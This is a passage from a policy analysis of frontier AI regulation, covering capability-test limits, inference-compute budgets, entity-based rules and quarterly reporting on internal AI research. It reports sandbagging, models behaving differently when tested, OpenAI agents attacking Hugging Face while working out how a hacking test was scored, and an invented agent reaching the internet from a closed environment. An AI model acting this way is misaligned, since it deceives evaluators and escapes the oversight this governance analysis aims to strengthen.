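Heim and Koessler note that small changes in a prompt's wording can change a model's answers. Scores also rise if the test questions were in the training data. A fixed procedure would make scores more comparable, but it could miss abilities that a more patient tester would find.

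A failed test is also weaker evidence than a passed one. If a model fails all *n* independent attempts, the highest success rate that is still consistent with this result at 95% confidence is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails a test 10 times in a row, its true success rate could still be 26%. After 100 failures in a row, the rate could still be 3%, and someone who made 100 attempts at that rate would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A law that relied on failed tests would need to state how many attempts were enough.

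### Testing at several budgets

A test run with a small reasoning budget can miss abilities, so Caparelli Piochi proposes technical annexes that would make the European code of practice more specific about inference compute. Developers would declare the largest reasoning budget that anyone can select for a single call to the model and run their dangerous-capability tests at that budget. In high-risk applications, they would also keep full records of the model's reasoning and show them to auditors on request.

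Providers already count reasoning tokens, and Ansari notes that Google lets customers choose among four levels of reasoning for its Gemini 3 models.

A token budget per call is a weak limit for agents, however, because one task can involve hundreds of calls, as Caparelli Piochi observes. With a maximum of 100,000 tokens per call, an agent that makes 500 calls can use 50 million tokens. A regulator could avoid this problem by setting budgets for whole attempts and asking for the score at each budget.

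The table estimates what this would cost for the example model, assuming 50 tasks with 100 attempts each. It uses the chip prices from Heim and Koessler's estimates for training, so real costs would probably be several times higher.

| Tokens per attempt | Compute for 5,000 attempts (FLOP) | Share of pre-training compute | Chip cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2×10^21 | 0.006% | $1,400 |
| 10 million | 2×10^22 | 0.06% | $14,000 |
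| 100 million | 2×10^23 | 0.6% | $140,000 |
| 1 billion | 2×10^24 | 5.6% | $1.4 million |

The largest budget accounts for 90% of the cost. A developer could save most of the money by making only 10 attempts per task at that budget, but a run of failures would then be much weaker evidence. It could also estimate the score at a billion tokens from scores at smaller budgets. This would be reasonable for hacking tasks, where AISI saw steady gains, but the estimate would be too high for tasks where scores plateau.

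The chip costs don't include the cost of the people who design the tests, check unusual results and try to draw out hidden abilities. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that evaluators for biological weapons need rare expertise and may have to handle information that governments keep secret.

Caparelli Piochi acknowledges gaps in the proposal. The developer of an open model cannot control how much inference its users buy, so it could only disclose suitable budgets in the model's documentation. The reasoning records would help auditors only if they reflected how the model reached its answer, which researchers cannot yet guarantee.

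### Saturated tests and models that underperform

Tests also become outdated quickly. When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was about 0.5%. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra got a nearly perfect score with one harness. METR says its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and two of its three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were above that limit.

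Saturation, where many models score close to 100% on a test, is less of a problem for a trigger than for a ranking, because a regulator needs to know only whether a model has reached the passing level. But once nearly every new model passes, the trigger no longer separates the more dangerous ones from the rest. The regulator then needs a harder test, and developers may finish their next models before it is ready.

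A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Heim and Koessler warn that a company could make its model underperform on purpose, and that a deceptive model could do so by itself. Researchers call this sandbagging. A legal trigger gives companies a reason to sandbag because a high score would bring new duties, whereas on ordinary benchmarks they usually want high scores to attract customers.

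METR judged that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were mainly trying to understand how their hacking test was scored. That is different from deliberately scoring badly, but a model that can work out how a test is scored could also work out how to fail it. Regulators could compare test results with records of actual use. If a model fails a task in a test and later does it for staff, the test result was a false negative.

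### Who runs the tests

Developers run most tests of their own models, and a regulator usually sees only the results they report. Ansari rates such reporting as technically ready but notes that a published result does not independently prove that the test took place as described. He finds the reporting adequate in four of the nine applicable combinations of cheater and resources, partly adequate in three and inadequate in two.

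In an expert survey by Oxford researchers, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), most participants agreed that companies should publicly disclose when a model passes a threshold, but they did not agree on what else companies should do. The survey report also warns that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold.

Outside testers would reduce this conflict of interest. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive has called for third-party evaluators. They would need access to the version that staff use, because safeguards could make the public version fail a capability test that the internal version would pass. Trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that can certify which model produced an answer, could eventually confirm that the evaluators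 and the developer were referring to the same model. Ansari expects providers to need two to three years to build this into their services.

The European Commission has been able to demand access to leading models since 2 August 2026, so it can do some testing of its own, but its evaluation unit has only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By October it was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies about their safety measures, with advice from the 60 experts on its scientific panel (Arab48, 2026, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*). A team of 36 could check a few doubtful results, but it could not repeat every developer's tests at several budgets.

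### Compute as a filter for evaluations

Heim and Koessler propose to address these problems by using compute as a first filter and choosing safeguards based on test results. A developer could take precautions as soon as its model crossed the compute threshold, then drop those that the tests showed to be unnecessary.

In its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body representing leading developers, also calls compute an initial filter at best. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* likewise argues that deployment rules should depend on whether a model actually poses a risk, which only evaluations can determine.

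The strongest reason for this order is that someone has to decide which models to test. A developer can calculate training compute before a run begins, but can only test a model that already exists. Testing every model would also take the most compute, relative to training, for small models. All four budgets in the table together would use about 6% as much compute as pre-training the example model. The same tests would use 37% as much compute as training the student model, which has 2×10^10 active parameters and 5×10^12 training tokens.

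But a compute filter can also leave some models untested. DeepSeek-R1 would have fallen below the European threshold, so it would have been evaluated only if someone chose to do so. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that a compute threshold may exclude small models with harmful capabilities. Ranking models by training compute is also less reliable now that developers differ widely in how they use reinforcement learning and inference.

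A lower threshold that triggered only tests would catch more of these models. Heim and Koessler call a threshold of 10^24 FLOP very cautious and warn that it could burden companies whose models turn out to be harmless. Their objection is weaker if crossing the threshold leads only to a screening test. The first three budgets would cost the example model's developer about $155,000 at the table's chip prices, and full duties would apply only if the model passed. This rule would cover R1 but miss the student model, which took 6×10^23 FLOP to train.

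A test result could also trigger the duties for models below even that threshold. If an outside researcher found a dangerous ability in a small released model and alerted the regulator, the regulator could apply the full duties regardless of training compute. The European power to designate a model comes close to this. But outsiders can't test a model they haven't seen, so this trigger would cover a company's in-house models only if the company had to test them before using them and report the results.

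## Duties on the developer and regular reports on internal use

Some proposals put the duty on the company rather than singling out models by their training compute or test scores. Under this approach, called entity-based regulation, a law covers developers based on features such as their spending or revenue, and regulates how they build and use AI, whichever model they are running.

### The case for regulating the company

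Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) cited their article in a May 2026 letter to President Trump, when his administration was reportedly planning to screen new models before release.

The capability of a leading AI system comes from its model, its compute and its scaffolding, the software and tools that let the model act. A company can improve the scaffolding or add compute without changing the model, so a threshold based on the model alone may soon be out of date. But the same company pays for all three, and its spending shows how seriously it is working at the frontier. ARI therefore recommended selecting developers by how much they spend, instead of selecting models.

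Internal use is another reason to place duties on the developer, because many of its risks depend on company practices, such as who can change an agent's instructions, how well the company protects model parameters, and how much of the agents' work anyone checks. These practices usually apply to several models at once. When OpenAI restricted Astra in August 2026, much of the reinforcement learning work moved to its other models. A duty on the company would still apply after a move like that.

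In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a standing team, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, to examine each large developer's safety practices. The proposal is part of *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, its blueprint for a federal law.

### Small firms, subsidiaries and large companies

The most obvious weakness of placing duties on the developer is that a small firm can build a dangerous model. At the 2024 chip prices Heim and Koessler used, training the small student model from earlier sections would cost about $420,000, far below any proposed spending threshold. ARI accepts this, and limits its blueprint to "a handful of well-resourced frontier developers" because it thinks the most pressing risks lie there. That is plausible for automated AI research, which takes a lot of compute, but less so for a small model with one dangerous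 skill, which only a capability trigger would catch.

A spending threshold can also miss a company with many agents if it leaves out the cost of running them. At the same prices, 30,000 agents running on the example model would cost about $13 million a year for the tokens they write, or about $150 million if they read ten new tokens for each one they wrote. Neither sum would count towards the $100 million threshold in ARI's proposals, which covers only training.

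A company might also split itself up to stay below a threshold. In May, ARI addressed this by adding up the figures for all affiliated companies. This works for subsidiaries but not for independent partners. If one company pre-trains a model and an unrelated one does heavy reinforcement learning on it, as Moonshot and Cursor did, neither has to count the other's spending.

Other companies are large for reasons unrelated to AI. A supermarket chain with billions in sales may train only a small model to predict demand. ARI's May letter addressed this by counting only revenue from AI products, and only for companies that develop frontier models. Laws that count all revenue need another test to exclude companies like the supermarket chain, and so far that test has been training compute.

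### How the proposed thresholds differ

The proposal in ARI's May letter would have covered any developer that spent at least $100 million on compute for training frontier models in the previous 12 months, and any frontier developer with at least $500 million a year in AI revenue. But the letter did not define a frontier model, and the usual definitions rely on training compute, so the proposal did not fully avoid the problem it was meant to solve.

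The August blueprint explicitly restored the compute threshold. It covers developers that have trained, or started training, a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and that spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. ARI concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy for capability", since better algorithms let smaller training runs match today's leading models. It wants the regulator to review the threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually adopt a definition based on capability, with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body.

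Requiring both conditions keeps the number of covered companies small, but it reopens the counting gap. A company that trained four models the size of the example model in a year would spend just over $100 million, enough to meet the spending condition. It still wouldn't be covered, because each model would use only 3.6×10^25 FLOP, too little to meet the compute condition.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, also uses both compute and financial thresholds. Like California's law, it counts a developer's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards a threshold of 10^26 operations. A company above that threshold is a "large frontier developer" if, over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It is "very large" if they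 had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the same period.

The bill defines spending more broadly than ARI does. It includes money spent on AI development, security and evaluation as well as training, so the cost of running research agents could count. Read literally, the bill's definition of an affiliate covers only companies linked through an intermediary, so a direct parent might not count. This looks like a drafting slip, but it could have serious consequences if a court applied the wording as written.

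The table applies the thresholds to four invented companies. The first two each spent about $140 million on a single training run in the past year and $3 billion on AI development over three years.

| Invented company | ARI, May 2026 | ARI, August 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with a 2×10^26 FLOP model and $2 billion a year in AI revenue | Covered | Covered | Large developer | Large developer |
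| Research lab with a 2×10^26 FLOP model and no revenue | Covered | Covered | Basic duties only | Basic duties only |
| Developer that trained four example models in a year and earns $600 million from AI | Covered, if these are frontier models | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Start-up that distilled one small model for $420,000 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

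A research lab with nothing on sale is the most important case for internal use, because it may keep all its models in-house. ARI's blueprint has no revenue condition, so it covers such a lab. The FRONTIER Act's revenue threshold is much lower than California's $500 million in one year, but a lab with no revenue still avoids the heavier duties, however much it spends.

The FRONTIER Act also requires the official in charge, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to review the thresholds at least every two years, and lets the official raise them but not lower them. At the pace Stix and colleagues assume, better algorithms would cut the compute needed for a given capability to a ninth in two years. The Under Secretary would have to take that into account but could not lower the thresholds in response.

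### Internal use under the FRONTIER Act

The bill uses "deploy" only for making a model available to a third party, so its public transparency reports begin at release, as California's do. Other duties cover internal use. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether to use a model in-house. Every three months it must also send the Under Secretary a confidential summary of an assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use. It can propose a different schedule, but the Under Secretary must agree, whereas a Californian developer sets its own schedule.

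The FRONTIER Act has much stronger incident rules than California's law. Loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened, and must say whether internal use was involved. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues in an August 2026 report on automated AI research that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack on Hugging Face. The federal bill probably would have, if the model involved was above the compute threshold.

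Large developers would need a yearly outside audit to check whether they follow their own frameworks. Very large ones would also need a licensed verification organisation to judge whether those frameworks are good enough. These verifiers could see unredacted records, would report at least every six months, and would have to cover internal use. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

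The bill requires as little in its quarterly summary as California does. It sets no minimum content and requires no figures on agents, compute or automated research. The Under Secretary may prescribe "approaches, formats, and procedures" for reports and might use that power to ask for such figures, but a company could argue that prescribing a format does not create a new duty to disclose. The bill's ban on misleading statements applies only to the public transparency reports, though federal criminal law already forbids knowingly false statements to the government.

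The summary also covers only "frontier models", so like California's it leaves out agents running on a model below the threshold.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, takes a different approach. As the Institute for Progress describes it, the bill would require reports about an internal model that, without being prompted, had shown it could materially accelerate or automate AI research. This capability trigger is designed for models that nobody outside the company can test, but it depends on the company noticing the ability and admitting it.

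### ARI's quarterly filings

ARI's blueprint contains the most detailed plan for closing the content gap. The plan is modeled on American securities law, which requires listed companies to file a report every quarter and another soon after any major event. Each covered developer would report quarterly on how far it had automated its AI research, and would report any material change within four business days of discovering it.

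These filings would describe a developer's research as a whole, so they would include agents running on a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. The most important figure is the share of compute that goes to autonomous work in each of four categories of activity. Congress would set the categories, and the regulator would write the detailed measurement rules. ARI prefers measures that an auditor can check. Companies' own estimates, such as how many hours of researcher time the agents' work was equivalent to, would only supplement them.

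In each filing, the company would also describe its human oversight, including the share of the agents' output that a person had examined. It would have to assess itself against a fixed test of meaningful oversight. The criteria are whether people can and do step in before the company builds on an AI system's work, whether the work arrives slowly enough for a supervisor to check each action, whether supervisors have the information they need, and whether the review process gives them real control.

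The blueprint would be stronger if developers also had to report the total number of operations, because a share depends on the company's other computing too.

The four-day rule depends on what counts as a material change, which the blueprint leaves to the regulator. Anthropic's estimate of the share of research that Claude "leads" rose by about 25 percentage points between February and August 2026, or roughly four points a month. If a company had to report only sudden jumps, a steady rise like this might never lead to a filing. Under a rule requiring a report whenever the share had risen ten points since the last filing, a fast enough rise would have led to at least one report between quarterly filings, and a slower rise would show in the quarterly figures.

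The filings would be confidential and exempt from public records requests, and only the category on safety, evaluation and oversight would have public summaries. The government would also publish a yearly report combining information from all the companies. The regulator could check a filing by examining the company's internal records or having an accredited verifier examine them. ARI would penalise developers for knowingly false statements and for failing to keep records, but not for correcting honest mistakes.

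### What the Institute for Progress would have companies publish

The Institute for Progress asks for more information than ARI and would rely less on the law to get it. It wants companies to publish how their compute divides among pre-training, reinforcement learning, other post-training, other research and customer use. It also wants to know how much compute goes to experiments designed by AI and how much to those designed by people. The other metrics it wants include the number of human research staff, the difficulty of the tasks companies delegate, how often a person reviews each type of task, and the gap in ability between a company's internal and public models.

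Several of these would help with both the counting gap and the content gap, since they include the split between pre-training and reinforcement learning. The difference between internal and public models would show how much outside testing of released products misses.

The institute does not want Congress to make these measures compulsory. It recommends that the law require companies only to report incidents, protect whistleblowers, and publish information about risk management and the documents that describe how they want their models to behave. It hopes that employees and industry bodies will persuade companies to share the rest, as OpenAI did in 2020 when it published details of GPT-3's training.

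But the institute also acknowledges that companies disclose most of this information only partially or not at all. ARI argues that disclosure must be mandatory and uniform because the evidence comes from internal deployments, which developers have an incentive to keep private. ARI's argument is stronger, at least for a small set of core figures, because even the companies that publish the most about themselves use different measures. Anthropic reports the share of its research that Claude leads, while OpenAI reports agent-workdays, and outsiders cannot convert one into the other.

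There is still a good case for making some of the figures public, as the institute wants. Researchers disagree about whether automation is speeding up AI progress, and they can't settle the question with data that only a few officials have seen. A law could require companies to file their figures confidentially and have the regulator publish industry totals more often than once a year.

### A specimen report

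The sample quarterly report below combines these proposals. The company trained its largest model with 2×10^26 FLOP and runs 30,000 research agents on the example model, which took 3.6×10^25 FLOP to train. The company and all the figures are invented, and the agents' compute covers only the tokens they write. The last column shows whether each line would appear in a training-compute filing like the European one, which gives a total and explains how the company estimated it.

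| Line | Invented entry | Source of the line | In a training-compute filing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of largest model | 2.0×10^26 FLOP | European notice | Yes |
| Method of estimating it | Count of tokens and parameters | European notice | Yes |
| All compute used this quarter | 1.33×10^26 FLOP: pre-training 30%, reinforcement learning 15%, other research 19%, customers 36% | Institute for Progress | No |
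| Compute used by research agents | 4.7×10^24 FLOP, all on a model trained with 3.6×10^25 FLOP | Newsom's expert group | No |
| Share of compute going to autonomous work | Coding 60%, experiments 25%, planning 2% | ARI | No |
| Compute for AI-designed and human-designed experiments | One to three | Institute for Progress | No |
| Agents' output that a person examined | One change in 400 | ARI | No |
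| Test of meaningful oversight | Met for planning and experiments; not met for coding, because work arrives too fast to check | ARI | No |
| Score on AI research tasks | Best internal model 71%, best public model 58% | Institute for Progress | No |
| Agents' work in researcher-hours | 2 million, by the company's own estimate | ARI, as a supplement | No |
| First internal use of newest model | 11 January; no release planned | Added to measure the timing gap | No |
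| Material changes | Coding share rose from 41% to 60% in February; company then restricted agents' access to training code | ARI | No |
| Incidents during internal use | One agent reached the internet from a closed test environment | FRONTIER Act | No |

A training-compute filing would contain only the first two lines, and those lines would stay the same next quarter unless the company trained the model further or built a bigger one. An official who read the whole page would also learn that most coding compute goes to autonomous work and that people can't keep up with it.

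A regulator that knew which chips the company used could tell whether the reported total was plausible. Using 1.33×10^26 FLOP in 90 days, for example, would take about 183,000 Nvidia A100 chips running at 30% of peak speed. Chip records would not confirm how the company divided that total, so an examiner would need job logs and would have to decide whether, for example, an agent that asked a person one question in eight hours was working autonomously. Nobody can really check the estimate of researcher-hours. The date of first use and the share of changes that people reviewed should be in the company's own records.

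### Objections to regular reports

Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a response to a Senate proposal, warns that conflicting state and international rules raise the cost of compliance. It favors voluntary standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which companies help to write and the government can update easily. The cost argument is weak for the quarterly figures alone, because a company that spends more than $100 million a year on training can afford to write four short reports and probably tracks most of the numbers already. The argument applies better to the FRONTIER Act as a whole, with its audits, registration, fees and outside assessments. To reduce duplication, ARI would let compliance with the federal rule satisfy any state requirement that covers the same conduct and is no stricter.

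Voluntary standards adapt faster than laws, but companies with the most to hide can ignore them, so regulators learn the least about those companies.

Trade secrets are a more serious concern, because a competitor could learn from the split between pre-training and reinforcement learning which methods were working. The Institute for Progress thinks that publishing industry-wide measures would change little, because most leading companies in the United States and China already understand the general technical picture. It accepts that some details of new breakthroughs should stay private. Confidential filings reduce the risk from competitors, though former officials may later work for those competitors.

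Collecting the reports in one place would also create a target for spies. The company's admission in the specimen that it can't check its coding agents would be especially useful to someone planning to tamper with its code. ARI wants security controls that match the sensitivity of the filings, and the FRONTIER Act limits access to staff with a specific need to know, but neither can rule out a leak. The filings would add some risk to a problem that already exists, because companies themselves hold far more valuable material. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing model parameters from American companies.

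Companies could also manipulate the measures. Suppose agents make two million changes to a company's code in a quarter and people review 5,000 of them, or one in 400. If the company picks the 5,000 shortest changes, it can still report a rate of one in 400 while checking almost nothing important. An examiner could prevent this by choosing the sample at random, or by requiring separate rates for sensitive work such as changes to training code. The definition of "autonomous" is harder to police. A company could have staff click to approve each batch of work and call all of it supervised, which is presumably why ARI's oversight test includes whether supervisors can assess what they approve.

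ARI promises that no developer will face a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone, but it also says that findings can tighten a company's reporting duties and affect whether it is complying with its framework. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise vague answers. Fixed numerical questions leave less room for vagueness than a narrative summary does.

Another criticism is that regular reporting could turn into secret licensing, in which officials press companies privately and companies have no published rule to appeal to. Part of this has already happened without any reporting law. The administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), and it did not publish its voluntary framework for reviewing models. ARI's *White House to keep AI regulatory framework secret* called the decision not to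 publish a dangerous mistake. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the government to disclose the framework's standards, requirements and structure.

ARI also wants developers' filings to stay mostly confidential. A government can publish its rules while protecting companies' data, as tax authorities do. The danger of private pressure is greatest when the same officials receive the reports and can stop a model's release. The FRONTIER Act requires a large developer to have a current disclosure statement on file before it develops or operates a frontier model. The statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and the section gives officials no grounds for refusing it. The Act's emergency powers go further, although the Secretary must give written reasons for a final order. Under ARI's blueprint, an emergency order lapses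 after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it.

### Federal proposals since October 2026

On 4 October, President Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it until 1 February 2027 to recommend how to oversee AI. Clayton has said the group is considering mandatory reporting for developers, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). His main example was incident reporting, after Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. In early December the group gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The commitments companies made to the White House in September are voluntary, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that missed the deadline.

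Three days after Trump set up the group, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed federal standards, outside audits and a duty to disclose material safety and security risks (MeriTalk, *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*). ARI returned to the subject later that month with a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (Center for American Progress, 2026) calls for a special committee of both chambers to deal with automated AI research.

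A draft bill from Anthropic would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, which relies on reporting by Politico. The risk would also have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

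On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and proposed mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, along with access for evaluators similar to that of employees. He also suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026)). To enforce that wait, a regulator would need to know when internal use began and what the agents were working on, and training-compute filings include neither.

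*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three substantial bills that Congress had to consider by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. A revised FRONTIER Act, now led by Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal as well as external use. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require set levels of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

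None of these bills is law. The original FRONTIER Act went to committee on 23 July. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed it as still pending there. Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, but overriding a presidential veto takes 290 and 67. Wiblin thinks incident reporting and whistleblower protection might attract that much support, but that a strong standalone bill would struggle.

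The SAFE AI Act's timetable is another difficulty. Apart from the emergency powers, most of the Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it in spring 2027, government testing of in-house models would not start until autumn 2028. According to the Institute for Progress, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research could be fully automated by 2028. A duty to file quarterly figures could start much sooner because it doesn't require embedded evaluators.
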